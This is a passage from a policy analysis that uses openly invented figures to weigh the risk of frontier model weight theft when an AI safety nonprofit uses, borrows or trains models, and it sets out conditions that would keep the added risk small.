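The table applies the invented figures to the four positions. It assumes that five companies already hold frontier models, each with a 10 percent chance of theft per year, and that the nonprofit's yearly chance is between 2 and 30 percent.

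| Position | What a thief could take | Yearly chance that somebody loses a frontier model | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Uses a company's model through an interface | No weights, though a stolen account could give temporary use | 41%, unchanged | Tests of behaviour, and fine-tuning if the company offers it |
| (b) Runs open-weight models | Nothing new, unless the nonprofit trains in a dangerous ability | 41%, unchanged | Interpretability and fine-tuning, on models some months behind |
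| (c) Holds a copy of a company's closed weights | One of the best models available | 42–59% | The same work on a leading model, within the company's terms |
| (d) Trains its own frontier-capable model | The lab's model, its late checkpoints and its training methods | 42–59% | Everything, including experiments on training itself |

Position (b) allows most of the research in (c) with far less risk, and at a small fraction of the cost of SL4. It does not provide access to the newest models or the ability to check a particular company's claims.

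The chance of theft is the same in (c) and (d), but the harm may not be. A copy of a company's best model would probably be worth more to a thief than a model trained on $500 million a year. But a lab that trains its own model has more to defend over a longer time, and it produces training methods that can leak or be published. A lab that borrows weights can also delete its copy when an experiment ends, though this would not recover a copy already stolen. If the nonprofit had a 10 percent yearly chance of theft but kept the weights for only three months, it would add about 1.5 percentage points to that year's total chance of theft instead of 6.

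For (c) and (d), the added risk is small if most of these conditions hold:

- The model has no dangerous ability that open-weight models lack, or an open equivalent is at most a few months away. Outside evaluators should check this, because the lab has an interest in the answer.
- The lab is at least as hard to rob as the best-guarded company with a comparable model. On the invented figures, the lab adds less than one point only if its yearly chance of theft is below about 1.7 percent.
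- Nobody outside the lab gets a copy, since gifts of copies led to both known leaks of near-frontier weights.
- The lab reviews its papers and software for methods that would make other people's models more capable.
- It sells no access to the model and doesn't try to overtake the companies.

The first two conditions can partly replace each other. A model with a public equivalent needs little protection, while one with a unique and dangerous ability needs SL4 or more, depending on which states would want it. The other three conditions cost little and make sense in either case.

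The lab can't be sure of the first condition before it trains the model, because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. It could test checkpoints during the run and commit in advance to move or delete any that showed a dangerous ability and that it couldn't secure.
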